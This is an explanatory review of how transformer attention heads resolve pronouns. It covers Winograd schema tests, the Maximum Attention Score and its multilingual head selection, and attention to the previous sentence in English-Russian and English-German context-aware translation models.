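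They measured accuracy for whole models by adding "of" and a gap after the anaphor, as in "the economy of ___", and choosing the candidate to which the model gave the highest probability. The best version got 28% of the anaphors right without any training on bridging, compared with 36% for an older system with hand-designed features and 50% for a purpose-built neural one. Language models evidently learn some bridging relations from ordinary text. However, the test doesn't examine any head's attention, so it provides little evidence about whether the bridging heads contribute.

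### How a Winograd sentence removes easy cues

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small," the word "it" refers to the suitcase. Changing "small" to "big" makes "it" refer to the trophy. Number and gender don't help, since both nouns are singular and neuter. The four-rule system would fall back on the nearest noun and choose the suitcase both times, getting only the first sentence right.

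Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this as a test of machine understanding in 2010. He named them after an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis, in which city councilmen refuse demonstrators a permit "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated violence". *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules for writing such pairs. The two sentences, or twins, differ in only one or two words. Each has two noun phrases and a pronoun, and the change in wording switches the pronoun's antecedent. People should find both versions easy and natural.

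Two further rules exclude pairs that can be solved from vocabulary alone. The first excludes a sentence about women who stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant or carcinogenic, since pills cannot be pregnant. The second excludes one about a racecar that passes a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Pairs that meet all these conditions are hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of the collection and co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, managed about three an hour.

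The standard test set, WSC-273, has 273 sentences. A smaller one, PDP-60, has 60 pronoun problems from books, newspapers and magazines, without twin sentences. In one from *Little Women*, Mrs. March gives a mother tea and gruel while "she" dresses the baby as if it were her own. World knowledge identifies "she" as Mrs. March, because the baby already is the mother's own. But a preference for the subject of the previous clause gives the same answer, and without a twin, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two a system relied on.

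### The Maximum Attention Score

Klein and Nabi (2019), in *Attention Is (not) All You Need for Commonsense Reasoning*, tried to solve these problems by reading BERT-base's attention. They used all 144 heads together, without any training and without choosing the best head. For each candidate *c*, such as the trophy, let $A_c(l,h)$ be the attention weight between the pronoun and that candidate in head *h* of layer *l*. A mask $M_c(l,h)$ is 1 if *c* has the largest weight of the candidates in that head and 0 otherwise. The Maximum Attention Score is the candidate's share of the weights that survive the mask:

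$$\mathrm{MAS}(c) = \frac{\sum_{l,h} A_c(l,h)\, M_c(l,h)}{\sum_{c'} \sum_{l,h} A_{c'}(l,h)\, M_{c'}(l,h)}$$

Each head keeps its weight for the candidate it favours and drops the other. Suppose that a model has only four heads, with these invented weights for the version that ends in "too small":

| Head | Trophy | Suitcase | Kept for trophy | Kept for suitcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
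| B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Total | | | 0.28 | 0.42 |

The trophy scores 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40 and the suitcase 0.60, so the method correctly chooses the suitcase. Two heads favour the trophy and two favour the suitcase, but the two that favour the suitcase have larger weights. The score has an advantage over a simple vote because a head that attends mostly to separator tokens has little weight left for either noun and barely affects the result.

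To solve the twin sentence as well, the method needs at least one head whose weights change in response to "big". If head A swaps its two weights and the others stay the same, the totals become 0.58 for the trophy and 0.12 for the suitcase, and the method gets both sentences right. If no head's weights change, the method wrongly chooses the suitcase again. One such head can therefore be enough if its weights are large.

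The mask can also exaggerate small differences. If head B's weight on the suitcase were 0.21 instead of 0.15, the head would count toward the suitcase, whose score would rise from 0.60 to 0.89.

On PDP-60, the method answered 68.3% of the questions correctly (41 of 60). The previous best system, which used supervised training and three databases of world knowledge, got 66.7% (40 of 60). The lead is only one question, but it is impressive that attention weights from a general language model did as well as a system built for the task.

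Klein and Nabi's method scored 60.3% on WSC-273. Random guessing would get 50%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points on a test of this size, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The best earlier system in their comparison table, which searched the web for evidence, scored 57.1%, or about nine fewer correct answers. They also mention a language model that scored 62.6% after training on text that its developers had selected using the questions in such tests.

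The heads could beat 50% without using the whole sentence. Despite the rules, some WSC-273 sentences contain word associations that give away the answer. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, and people repair roofs much more often than trees. According to Kocijan and colleagues, human annotators found 37 such sentences. A method that solved all 37 by association and guessed on the other 236 would score about 57% on average. Klein and Nabi don't give separate results for these sentences, so association could explain most of their method's lead over guessing.

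### Choosing heads in six languages

The Maximum Attention Score includes every head, and most heads presumably have nothing to do with pronouns. *It's All in the Heads* (Tikhonov and Ryabinin, 2021) tested the score with only a few heads. The paper used 3,961 Winograd-style questions, assembled by Tikhonov and Ryabinin in six languages, and two multilingual models, BERT with 144 heads and XLM-R-Large with 384.

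To find useful heads, they trained a simple classifier for each language. They hid the pronoun behind a mask token and, for every head, subtracted the attention weight for the second candidate from the weight for the first. Logistic regression then learned how much each of these differences should count towards the answer. Tikhonov and Ryabinin ranked the heads by the size of their coefficients, averaged the ranks across languages and kept the top five, all of them in the higher layers. They then calculated the Maximum Attention Score of XLM-R-Large again with just those heads. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

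| | English | French | Japanese | Russian | Chinese | Portuguese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of questions | 2,325 | 83 | 959 | 315 | 16 | 263 | – |
| All 384 heads | 57.2 | 56.6 | 53.9 | 58.1 | 50.0 | 53.6 | 56.2 |
| Five random heads | 57.8 | 56.6 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 56.6 |
| Five chosen heads | 65.8 | 62.7 | 64.9 | 67.3 | 68.8 | 64.3 | 65.6 |

The published averages are not quite comparable. The 56.2 for all heads gives every question equal weight, so it depends mostly on English, while the other two averages give every language equal weight. On that basis, the average for all heads is 54.9. The Chinese figures mean little because there are only 16 questions, each worth more than 6 points.

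Five heads chosen at random do at least as well as all 384, so using fewer heads doesn't in itself hurt. The five selected heads score about 9 points higher than the random ones. Tikhonov and Ryabinin conclude that the choice of heads matters more than the exact attention values. As further support, a classifier trained on English with all 384 heads averaged 66.7% on the other languages, only slightly above the untrained score with the five selected heads.

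With all heads, the Maximum Attention Score is unsupervised, meaning that it uses no correct answers. The five heads behind the improvement were chosen using classifiers trained on correct answers, so the new score depends partly on those answers. The 65.6% should therefore be compared with supervised methods, even though nothing is trained after the heads are chosen.

The chosen heads also had an advantage on these questions. The classifiers trained on 80% of each language's questions, and the final scores seem to cover all of them, since 62.7% in French matches 52 out of 83. Most of the test questions would therefore have been used to pick the heads. Testing on a language that the classifier never saw only partly solves this, because the Portuguese set is a translation of English Winograd sentences that are also in the English set. With only five heads and thousands of questions, the scores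 are probably only slightly inflated, but measuring this would require new questions.

Multilingual BERT did much worse, averaging 51.6% with all its heads, which is barely better than guessing. Choosing five heads in the same way raised its unweighted average over the five languages other than Portuguese from 52.6% to 54.3%. So heads that help with Winograd sentences are not a general feature of models with BERT's design. Size or training data may explain the difference from XLM-R-Large, but the two models differ in both, so the experiment doesn't show which matters.

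The direction of attention may also matter. Classifiers trained on English using multilingual BERT's attention weights averaged 54.2% on the other languages with the weights from the candidates to the pronoun, and 52.6% with the weights from the pronoun to the candidates. The usual test of a coreference head measures only the weights from the later mention to the earlier one, but BERT could also store the link at the noun.

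### How far later models have overtaken these scores

Models that use their full output, instead of attention weights alone, soon left the Maximum Attention Score far behind. Kocijan and colleagues collected these results on WSC-273:

| System | Year | Extra training for pronoun problems | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Attention Score, BERT-base | 2019 | none | 60.3 |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | none | 70.7 |
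| BERT, fine-tuned | 2019 | pronoun sentences | 72.5 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 2019 | WinoGrande | 90.1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | none | 88.3 |

WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 Winograd-style sentences written by crowd workers. People got 92.1% on 143 of the original Winograd sentences, and machines had almost matched them within a year of Klein and Nabi's paper. Kocijan and colleagues consider the original challenge largely overcome.

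Attention can also do much better if it is trained for the task. Klein and Nabi (2021), in *Attention-based Contrastive Learning for Winograd Schemas*, trained RoBERTa on twin sentences without telling it the answers. The training relied only on the fact that twins have opposite answers, so if the pronoun's attention favours the trophy in one sentence, it should favour the suitcase in the other. Training raised the model's score on the Winograd test from 67.8% to 84.1%. On the sentences used for training, the average gap in attention between the right and wrong candidates in the last three layers grew from 0.02 to 0.31.

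Most of the gain came from the part of the training that acts on attention, which reached 81% on its own. This doesn't prove that better attention caused the better answers, because the training could also change the rest of the network, and the final answers came from the model's word predictions.

### What Winograd tests measure

*Back to Square One* (Elazar, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) examined whether high scores come from understanding the sentences. The researchers trained RoBERTa-large on WinoGrande and deleted both candidate nouns from the test sentences, leaving fragments like "doesn't fit into because it is too large". The model still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase. It should only have been able to guess, but it got 60.7% right. Given only the clause containing the pronoun, it got 64.9% right.

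These scores are as high as the 60.3% that the Maximum Attention Score gets on complete sentences. The two results are not directly comparable, because RoBERTa-large is a bigger model and was trained on thousands of similar questions. But the RoBERTa-large scores show that a model can get about 60% on this test from associations between words, without information about how the nouns relate to the pronoun in the sentence.

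Elazar and colleagues also proposed a stricter way of scoring, in which a model gets a point only if it solves both twins. Random guessing then scores 25%. The trained RoBERTa's score on the complete sentences dropped from 89.7% to 79.4%, which is still far above chance. Klein and Nabi didn't score twins together. If almost all the sentences come in pairs, an accuracy of 60.3% could mean solving both twins in anywhere from 21% to 60% of pairs. At the low end, the method would give the same answer to both twins most of the time, and the heads would rarely respond to the word that differs between them.

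The third test used models that had not been trained on similar questions. It replaced the pronoun with one of the nouns and asked the model to fill a gap, as in "the trophy is too ___", with either "large" or "small". BERT, RoBERTa and a related model called ALBERT did no better than chance under the stricter scoring. Elazar and colleagues conclude that most of the progress up to then came from supervised training. GPT-3's 88.3% is harder to explain this way because it had no such training, although they point out that some of the test questions were in the text it learned from.

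More broadly, Kocijan and colleagues criticize Winograd sentences as a test of common sense. They write that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter was right when he predicted, in a 2011 email to Davis, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of problem. Levesque and others had expected that a machine would need common sense to solve it. Kocijan and colleagues also note that models which choose the correct antecedent often cannot identify the correct reason for it. The sentences also leave out many ordinary uses of pronouns, such as "I went to the hospital but they sent me home", where no earlier noun names the people "they" refers to.

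The most important question for attention heads is whether success on Winograd sentences carries over to ordinary pronouns. Porada (2025) found in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* that it often does not. He compared Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model, with Maverick, a system trained for coreference on OntoNotes, the source of the CoNLL-2012 data. Llama, which received 32 solved examples with each question, was more accurate on four of five Winograd-style test sets, but Maverick was more accurate on pronouns from natural texts.

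The smaller Llama 3.1 8B generally beat the Stanford sieve system on both Winograd sentences and natural texts, so performance on the two is related. But two good systems can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of test. Porada suggested that Llama might fail to use simple features such as gender and number, which are often needed in natural texts but never in Winograd sentences. Adding the correct features to the input made almost no difference, so the cause of the reversal remains unclear.

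The same could be true of heads. Head 5-4's 65% accuracy was measured on natural text, and its individual accuracy on Winograd sentences is unknown. Klein and Nabi published only a combined score for all 144 heads. Testing head 5-4 alone on complete twin pairs would show whether its output ever changes to a different antecedent when only the meaning changes.

Winograd sentences can also test translation. In an example that Kocijan and colleagues quote, a gardener uses the shovel more than the rake because "it" was poorly made. In German the shovel is *sie* and the rake is *er*, so the translated pronoun shows which tool "it" refers to. The 2021 test set that contains this example covers German, French and Russian. The translation systems its creators tried did badly, and they wrongly chose masculine forms more often than feminine ones, even though all the nouns referred to objects.

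## Attention from pronouns to the previous sentence in a translation model

Voita and colleagues built an English-Russian translation model that receives the previous sentence through a single attention layer, and they measured how that layer distributes its attention weights when the model processes a pronoun. They averaged the weights over the layer's eight heads, so their results describe the whole layer and, unlike the BERT results for head 5-4, don't show that any one head finds antecedents.

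### One attention layer for all context

The model is a six-layer transformer with a standard decoder and a modified encoder. In the bat example, a source encoder reads "It was hungry" and a context encoder reads "The bat left the tree". The first five layers of the two encoders share parameters. A special token at the start of the context sentence lets these layers distinguish it from the source sentence.

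Voita and colleagues report, without giving figures, that fully separate encoders didn't produce an accurate model in preliminary experiments. Müller and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, later tested a more limited kind of sharing in other models with several encoders. They used the same word embeddings in each encoder and found that this helped.

The two sentences meet only in the last layer of the source encoder. There, each source word attends to the other words of its own sentence, as usual, and also to the output of the context encoder. A gate then mixes the two results. If $c_i^{\text{self}}$ is what source word *i* gets from its own sentence and $c_i^{\text{ctx}}$ is what it gets from the context, then:

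$$g_i = \sigma\left(W_g\,[\,c_i^{\text{self}},\; c_i^{\text{ctx}}\,] + b_g\right) \qquad\qquad c_i = g_i \odot c_i^{\text{self}} + (1 - g_i) \odot c_i^{\text{ctx}}$$

The matrix $W_g$ and the vector $b_g$ are learned, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so each entry has its own gate value. Suppose an entry is 2.0 in the vector from the source sentence and −1.0 in the vector from the context. With a gate value of 0.9, the mixture is 0.9 × 2.0 + 0.1 × (−1.0) = 1.7, and the context hardly matters. With a gate value of 0.4, the mixture is 0.2.

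This design makes the model easier to analyse than one that reads both sentences as a single text, because all information from the context must pass through the attention layer. It also makes the task harder in one respect, because the context encoder processes "bat" without access to the sentence that contains "it", so the model has to link the two words in a single attention step.

However, a large weight on "bat" has little effect if the gate is close to 1, and Voita and colleagues don't report gate values. Their results therefore show which context words the layer attends to most, but not how much information from those words reaches the decoder. Averaging over heads could also hide a specialised head, as in Lin and colleagues' test of reflexives.

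The training data were 2 million English-Russian sentence pairs from film and television subtitles. A preceding subtitle counted as context only if it appeared within seven seconds of the current one. The development and test sets each had 10,000 examples from films not in the training data.

### Which words attend to the context

Voita and colleagues define useful attention as the total weight on context words, leaving out punctuation and the start and end markers, which get most of the layer's weight. They suggest that the model attends to the markers when it needs nothing from the context. For each English word that occurred at least ten times in the test set, they calculated its average useful attention. These words had the most:

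| Rank | All positions | Useful attention | Excluding first words | Useful attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | it | 0.376 | it | 0.342 |
| 2 | yours | 0.338 | yours | 0.341 |
| 3 | yes | 0.332 | ones | 0.318 |
| 4 | I | 0.328 | 'm | 0.301 |
| 5 | yeah | 0.314 | you | 0.287 |
| 6 | you | 0.311 | am | 0.274 |
| 7 | ones | 0.309 | I | 0.262 |
| 8 | 'm | 0.298 | 's | 0.260 |
| 9 | wait | 0.281 | one | 0.259 |
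| 10 | well | 0.273 | won | 0.258 |

"It" comes first in both lists, although over 60% of its context attention still goes to markers and punctuation. Several other words in the lists are also ambiguous when translated into Russian. A familiar "you" addressed to one person takes a different pronoun and different verb endings from a polite or plural "you". "I" has only one translation, but a Russian past-tense verb shows whether the speaker is male or female, and the previous sentence may contain a clue.

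"Yes", "yeah" and "well" are harder to explain this way. They usually open short sentences, and they drop out of the list when the first word of each sentence is excluded. Voita and colleagues found that attention to context is generally higher in short sentences and near the start of a sentence. They connect the higher attention near the start with English speakers' tendency to mention familiar things before new ones.

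Useful attention also rises with the length of the context sentence. Softmax alone could produce some of this increase. Suppose the exponentials for the two markers add up to 20 and each context word adds 1. Five words would then get 5/25, or 20%, of the attention, and 15 words would get 15/35, or 43%, even though no word had become more relevant.

More attention to the context doesn't reliably mean a greater improvement in translation, either. The model attends to the context much more when translating short sentences than long ones, but the translations of short sentences don't improve correspondingly more. The high position of "it" in the list is therefore a reason to look at how the model translates "it", but it doesn't show that the context improves the translation.

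### Overall translation quality

Voita and colleagues measured overall quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that reflects how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one:

| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
| No context | 29.46 |
| Previous sentence, separately encoded | 30.14 |
| Same model, tested with shuffled context | 29.69 |
| Next sentence, separately encoded | 29.31 |
| Both sentences read as one text | 29.53 |

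Adding the previous sentence as context raises BLEU by about 0.7 points. Giving the same trained model context sentences from other examples removes 0.45 points of that gain, so the model evidently uses the content of the context. The remaining 0.23 points are not a significant improvement over the model without context, according to Voita and colleagues' slides.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, questioned whether such gains come from context at all. They trained similar gated models on the same 2 million sentence pairs, with a one-layer context encoder. Some models received the real previous sentence, some received randomly chosen words, and some received the same sentence every time. They also varied the dropout rate, which is the proportion of the network's values that training randomly sets to zero to prevent overfitting:

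| Input to the context encoder | BLEU, dropout 0.1 | BLEU, dropout 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No context encoder | 30.3 | 31.1 |
| Previous sentence | 30.9 | 31.1 |
| Random words | 30.7 | 31.1 |
| One fixed sentence | 30.8 | 31.1 |

With low dropout, the previous sentence adds 0.6, close to the original gain, but random words add 0.4. With higher dropout, the advantage disappears. Li and colleagues conclude that the context encoder mainly acts as a source of noise, which makes training more robust.

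The two experiments are compatible. A model trained with real context can come to depend on it and then do worse when the context is shuffled, even if a better-regularised model without context would reach the same BLEU. But the re-test means that a gain of 0.7 in overall BLEU is weak evidence for anaphora resolution. Most sentences don't contain an ambiguous pronoun, and Li and colleagues didn't test pronouns separately. *A Case Study on Context Encoding* (Appicharla, Gain and colleagues, 2023) found that a related English-German model had the same pronoun accuracy, 46%, whether it was trained with random sentences as context or with the two previous ones.

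The result for the next sentence is also less clear than it first seemed. Voita and colleagues reasoned that the next sentence gives as much information about the topic as the previous one but less about what a pronoun refers to. Only the previous sentence helped, so they took the gain as a sign that the model uses links such as anaphora and not just the topic.

Wong, Maruf and Haffari (2020), in *Contextual Neural Machine Translation Improves Translation of Cataphoric Pronouns*, tested a different context-aware model in the same English-Russian setting. Adding the next sentence as context improved BLEU significantly, and about as much as adding the previous one. This gain could still involve pronouns, because some pronouns come before the noun they refer to, as when "he" precedes a sentence that names Richard. An automatic resolver classified about 16% of pronouns in English subtitles this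 way. The next sentence is therefore not a clean control for topic, and its failure to help in the original experiment may be specific to the model used there.

### Gains for "it" by gender and number

Sentences with ambiguous pronouns are a better test. Voita and colleagues took pairs of consecutive subtitles from a large held-out collection and kept those in which Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit linked a pronoun to something in the previous sentence. For 11,128 such sentences with "it", context raised BLEU from 25.4 to 26.6.

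In 6,604 of these, the antecedent was itself a pronoun, which usually doesn't reveal the Russian gender. In the other 4,524, the antecedent was a noun, and the gain was 2.2 BLEU. BLEU scores can't be averaged exactly, but the two figures suggest that sentences with a pronoun antecedent gained only about 0.5. The context therefore seems to help most when it contains a noun whose gender the model can use.

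In an example from Voita and colleagues' slides, the source sentence begins "It was locked up in the hold", and the previous sentence is "You left money unattended?" The Russian word for money is plural, so the translation has to begin *oni byli zaperty*. A masculine antecedent would require *on byl zapert*, a feminine one *ona byla zaperta* and a neuter one *ono bylo zaperto*. Choosing the wrong gender or number makes all three words wrong, which is why these errors can lower the BLEU score even though BLEU doesn't count pronouns separately.

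Voita and colleagues then grouped the sentences with a noun antecedent by the Russian form of "it" in the human translation:

| Form of "it" | Sentences | No context | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine | 2,403 | 21.8 | 26.6 | +4.8 |
| Plural | 1,141 | 18.2 | 22.5 | +4.3 |
| Neuter | 862 | 22.1 | 24.0 | +1.9 |
| Masculine | 2,509 | 26.9 | 27.2 | +0.3 |

The model without context tends to translate "it" as masculine, the most frequent form, so it does fairly well on masculine sentences. The large gains from adding context are for feminine and plural forms, where this default is wrong. The masculine score also rose slightly. It should have fallen if the context had merely made the model choose feminine and plural forms more often, so the model must be using something in the context that helps it choose the right form.

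The four groups contain 6,915 sentences in total, but the set they are supposed to divide has only 4,524, and this discrepancy is unexplained. The differences between the groups are large and follow the pattern a masculine default would produce, so a counting error probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

Results for other pronouns are more mixed. "You" gained 1.8 when its antecedent was a noun such as "officer", "Mom" or "honey". Such nouns can show how many people are being addressed and how familiar the speaker is with them. "I" gained only 0.6, presumably because its gender matters only in the past tense.

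### Attention compared with simple noun rules

These gains suggest that the model uses the antecedent, but the model could also predict the gender from the general content of the previous sentence. Voita and colleagues therefore checked whether attention focuses on the antecedent itself. They used examples in which CoreNLP had linked the pronoun to a noun phrase containing only one noun. For each example, they found the context word with the largest average attention weight, ignoring markers and punctuation. If that word was in the antecedent phrase, they counted the example as agreeing with CoreNLP.

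This criterion is looser than the one Clark and colleagues used for BERT, because the selected word doesn't have to be the head word. If the antecedent is "my heart", attention to "my" also counts. For comparison, three simple rules choose a random noun, the first noun or the last noun in the context sentence. The table gives the percentage of agreement with CoreNLP:

| Pronoun | Examples | Random noun | First noun | Last noun | Attention |
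|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| it | all | 69 | 66 | 72 | 69 |
| it | several nouns | 40 | 36 | 52 | 58 |
| you | all | 76 | 85 | 71 | 80 |
| you | several nouns | 42 | 63 | 29 | 67 |
| I | all | 74 | 81 | 73 | 78 |
| I | several nouns | 39 | 56 | 35 | 62 |

Across all examples, attention is no better than a good simple rule. For "it", attention agrees with CoreNLP 69% of the time, the same as choosing a random noun and 3 percentage points less than choosing the last noun. For "you" and "I", attention does worse than choosing the first noun.

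Many context sentences, however, contain only one noun. In those, all three rules are automatically right, but attention can still be wrong because it can fall on any word. The percentages imply that a little under half of the examples with "it" have a single noun, and that attention selects the antecedent in just over 80% of these single-noun examples, compared with about 90% for "you" and "I".

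The harder subset leaves these sentences out. The paper's text defines it as examples with "more than one noun" in the context, but the table captions define it as those with at least one. The captions must be wrong, because every example has an antecedent noun in its context sentence. "At least one" would therefore exclude nothing, and the scores would be the same as for the full set. Voita and colleagues' slides also describe the subset as having "several nouns in context".

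On this subset, attention agrees with CoreNLP more often than any rule does for every pronoun. For "it", attention agrees 58% of the time, compared with 52% for choosing the last noun. The best rule is the last noun for "it" but the first noun for "you" and "I", so a layer that had learned one fixed position could not have produced all three results.

The lead for "it" is more reliable than the other two. The full sets for "you" and "I" contain only about 700 sentences each, and judging by the percentages, fewer than half of those have several nouns in the context. With 300 examples or fewer, a lead of 4 or 6 points over the first noun could be chance. The set for "it" is more than six times as large.

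A stronger baseline would also be useful, such as a rule that chooses the last noun "it" can refer to, skipping people and plurals. This rule would avoid many of the last-noun rule's mistakes without using the sentence's meaning. The agreement rule in Clark and colleagues' four-rule system works in roughly this way. Attention that learned only this preference could also reach 58%. The experiment rules out the simplest positional explanations but not a combination of position and noun type.

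### Attention compared with CoreNLP and human readers

Agreement with CoreNLP is an imperfect measure of accuracy because CoreNLP makes mistakes too. Voita and colleagues therefore took 500 random examples with "it" from the harder subset and asked people to mark the antecedent or say that there was none. The assessors found a noun antecedent in the context sentence in 79% of the examples, or about 395. On these, the three methods chose the right antecedent this often:

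| Method | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| CoreNLP | 77 |
| Attention | 72 |
| Last noun | 54 |

Measured against human annotations, attention beats choosing the last noun by 18 points, compared with 6 points when CoreNLP was the standard. When attention was right and CoreNLP was wrong, the first test counted an error by attention. The human annotations correct this and are the best evidence in the study that the layer's weights match antecedents. The paper doesn't report how many assessors there were or how often they agreed.

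The 5-point difference between attention and CoreNLP is less certain. How often each of them was right alone, or together with the other, shows why:

| | CoreNLP right | CoreNLP wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Attention right | 53% | 19% |
| Attention wrong | 24% | 4% |

Only one of CoreNLP and attention is right on 43% of the examples, CoreNLP in about 95 cases and attention in about 75. If the two were equally accurate, a gap of 20 or more would occur by chance in roughly one sample out of eight. It would take a larger sample to tell whether CoreNLP is more accurate.

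The table also shows that the two methods often fail on different sentences. Both are wrong in only 4% of cases, compared with about 6% if their errors were unrelated, so always choosing the right method for each case would give 96% accuracy. Attention is therefore unlikely to have simply learned the same cues as CoreNLP. The small overlap also suggests that a coreference resolver could improve the translation model, or the reverse, though Voita and colleagues didn't try to combine them.

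### How CoreNLP selected the examples

CoreNLP was both one of the systems compared and the tool that selected the test sentences. The test included only examples in which CoreNLP had linked "it" to a noun in the previous sentence, so the links it missed did not lower its score.

The comparison also leaves out one kind of CoreNLP error. In the 21% of examples that were dropped, CoreNLP had linked "it" to a noun and the assessors had not. If these count as errors, CoreNLP was right in only about 61% of the original 500. The attention method also picks a word in each of these examples, so its score falls to about 57%. The model itself might do better than this suggests, because it can put its attention weight on the start and end markers when "it" has no antecedent in the context. Comparing the weight on the markers in the dropped and kept examples would show whether it does.

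The selection's effect on attention's own score is harder to predict. The sentences in which CoreNLP finds a link may be relatively easy, with clear agreement in number and few competing nouns. If so, 72% would overstate attention's score for "it" in general. A fairer test would start with random sentences containing "it" and have people annotate all of them before running both methods.

CoreNLP received only two sentences at a time, whereas coreference resolvers normally use links from earlier in a document. The translation model had the same two sentences, so the comparison is fair, but the 77% doesn't measure CoreNLP's performance on complete texts.

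### Which CoreNLP resolver was used

Voita and colleagues don't say which of CoreNLP's resolvers produced the links, so it is unclear whether this is a comparison with a rule-based system. Their citation suggests that it is, because the only coreference component in *The Stanford CoreNLP Natural Language Processing Toolkit* (Manning, Surdeanu and colleagues, 2014) is a rule-based version of the sieve system.

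But the toolkit had changed by 2018. According to Stanford NLP's *Stanford Deterministic Coreference Resolution System*, a December 2015 notice announced statistical and neural resolvers that run by default, so users had to request the rule-based one by name. Müller and colleagues used the neural resolver for English in 2018, and Voita and Sennrich worked on both that paper and the Russian one. It is therefore plausible, but not certain, that the Russian experiment also used a trained resolver.

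The choice matters because the three differ considerably in quality. Stanford NLP's *Coreference Resolution* lists these F1 scores on CoNLL-2012 for the general-purpose English versions:

| Resolver | How it works | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | hand-written rules | 49.5 |
| Statistical | trained on linguistic features | 56.2 |
| Neural | trained neural network | 60.0 |

Coming within 5 points of the neural resolver would be more impressive than coming within 5 points of the rules, but it is unclear from the paper which kind of resolver scored 77%. The 77% therefore can't be cited as the score of a rule-based system or compared directly with the four rules that Clark and colleagues tested against BERT.

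### Correct attention and correct translation

The study finds that context improves the translation of "it" and that attention often selects the pronoun's antecedent, but it doesn't test whether both happen in the same sentences. Voita and colleagues could have compared the gain in BLEU when attention selected the right noun with the gain when it selected a wrong one. If attention to the antecedent is what improves the translation, the gain should be much larger when attention selects the right noun.

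One of the paper's examples shows why this can't be taken for granted. The context sentence ends with the words "lost my heart to a face like yours", and the source sentence is "And you, no doubt, would have broken it." Attention correctly selects "heart", while CoreNLP gets the antecedent wrong and the last-noun rule would choose "face". But the usual Russian words for "heart" and "face", *serdtse* and *litso*, are both neuter, so a model that attended to "face" could still produce the right pronoun.

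Attention may select the right noun, but the gate may block most of the information or the decoder may not use it. Bawden and colleagues found no increased attention between pronouns and their antecedents in an earlier recurrent translation model, so this increase doesn't appear in every context-aware model.

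## Whether translation models use the context they attend to

Researchers have two main ways of checking whether a translation model uses the right context. Some compare the words the model attends to with the words human translators rely on. Others change the context and check whether the translation changes.

### Conflicting results from recurrent models

In *Neural Machine Translation with Extended Context*, Tiedemann and Scherrer (2017) trained a German-English model on film subtitles, placing the previous German sentence before the current one. The model was recurrent, so it processed text word by word and carried a running summary forward. When producing an English word, it placed an average of 4.9% of its attention on the previous sentence. The share was 12.9% for "she", 10.8% for "he", 10.0% for "it" and 9.9% for "they".

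These figures cover every word of the previous sentence, so the extra attention didn't necessarily go to the antecedent. Some other words had higher figures than the pronouns. About 26% of the attention from "yeah" and "yes" went to the previous sentence, and "it" was only 79th on the list. The 4.9% presumably counts each distinct word once, because the previous sentence got 7.1% of all attention in the test set. The 10% for "it" is modestly higher than that 7.1%.

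Bawden, Sennrich and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Discourse Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation*, looked for a more specific link, between a French pronoun and its English antecedent. They saw no increased attention between the two in their recurrent models, but they give no figures. Voita and colleagues, who did find such a link, consider their own model more suitable for this analysis because it has no recurrent connections and context can enter only through one attention layer. A recurrent decoder can carry a noun's gender forward in its hidden state without this showing in the attention weights.

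Bawden and colleagues' test results support this explanation. In one of their 200 hand-written examples, one speaker complains about flies and another offers to kill "it". The English stays the same, but the French for "flies" is the feminine *mouches* in one version and the masculine *moucherons* in another, so the correct pronoun changes from *la* to *le*. A model cannot distinguish the two versions by attending to the English word "flies". Models that received the previous sentence only through a separate encoder scored 47% to 50%, no better than guessing. The best model, whose decoder also produced the previous French sentence, scored 72.5%.

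### How a contrastive test works

In a contrastive test like this one, the model doesn't translate anything. It calculates how probable it finds several ready-made translations, and it passes if the correct one is the most probable. Müller and colleagues built a much larger test of this kind, ContraPro, from English-German subtitles. It has 12,000 examples, 4,000 each for *er*, *sie* and *es*. In one of them, the previous sentence mentions a bat (*eine Fledermaus*) and the source sentence is "It could get tangled in your hair." The log probabilities below are invented:

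| Translation | Pronoun | Log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Sie könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen. | correct | −9.4 |
| Er könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen. | wrong | −10.1 |
| Es könnte sich in deinem Haar verfangen. | wrong | −8.9 |

A model with these scores fails because it assigns a higher probability to the version with *es* than to the correct one. A model that always chose the same pronoun would score 33%. A transformer without context scored 47%, largely because it was right on 81% of the *es* examples. In 2,400 of the examples, context isn't necessary because the antecedent is in the same sentence as the pronoun.

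The Large Contrastive Pronoun Testset (Lopes et al., 2020) is a similar test for English-French. It has 14,000 examples in which "it" or "they" becomes *il*, *elle*, *ils* or *elles*. Each correct translation has only one wrong alternative, because French has two genders and the alternative keeps the number of the original (Post and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2023, *Escaping the sentence-level paradigm in machine translation*). Guessing therefore scores 50%, which makes French results look better than German ones.

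Müller and colleagues also trained Voita and colleagues' model on English-German and tested it on ContraPro. It scored 49%, only 2 points more than the transformer without context. When the antecedent was in the previous sentence, it scored 39% and the transformer without context scored 38%. This is surprising because the same design's attention found 72% of antecedents in the Russian experiment. Nobody measured its attention in German, and the German training data had no document boundaries, so some sentences came with unrelated context. Even if the model attends to "bat", it still has to infer that the German noun is feminine, because it never sees the previous German sentence.

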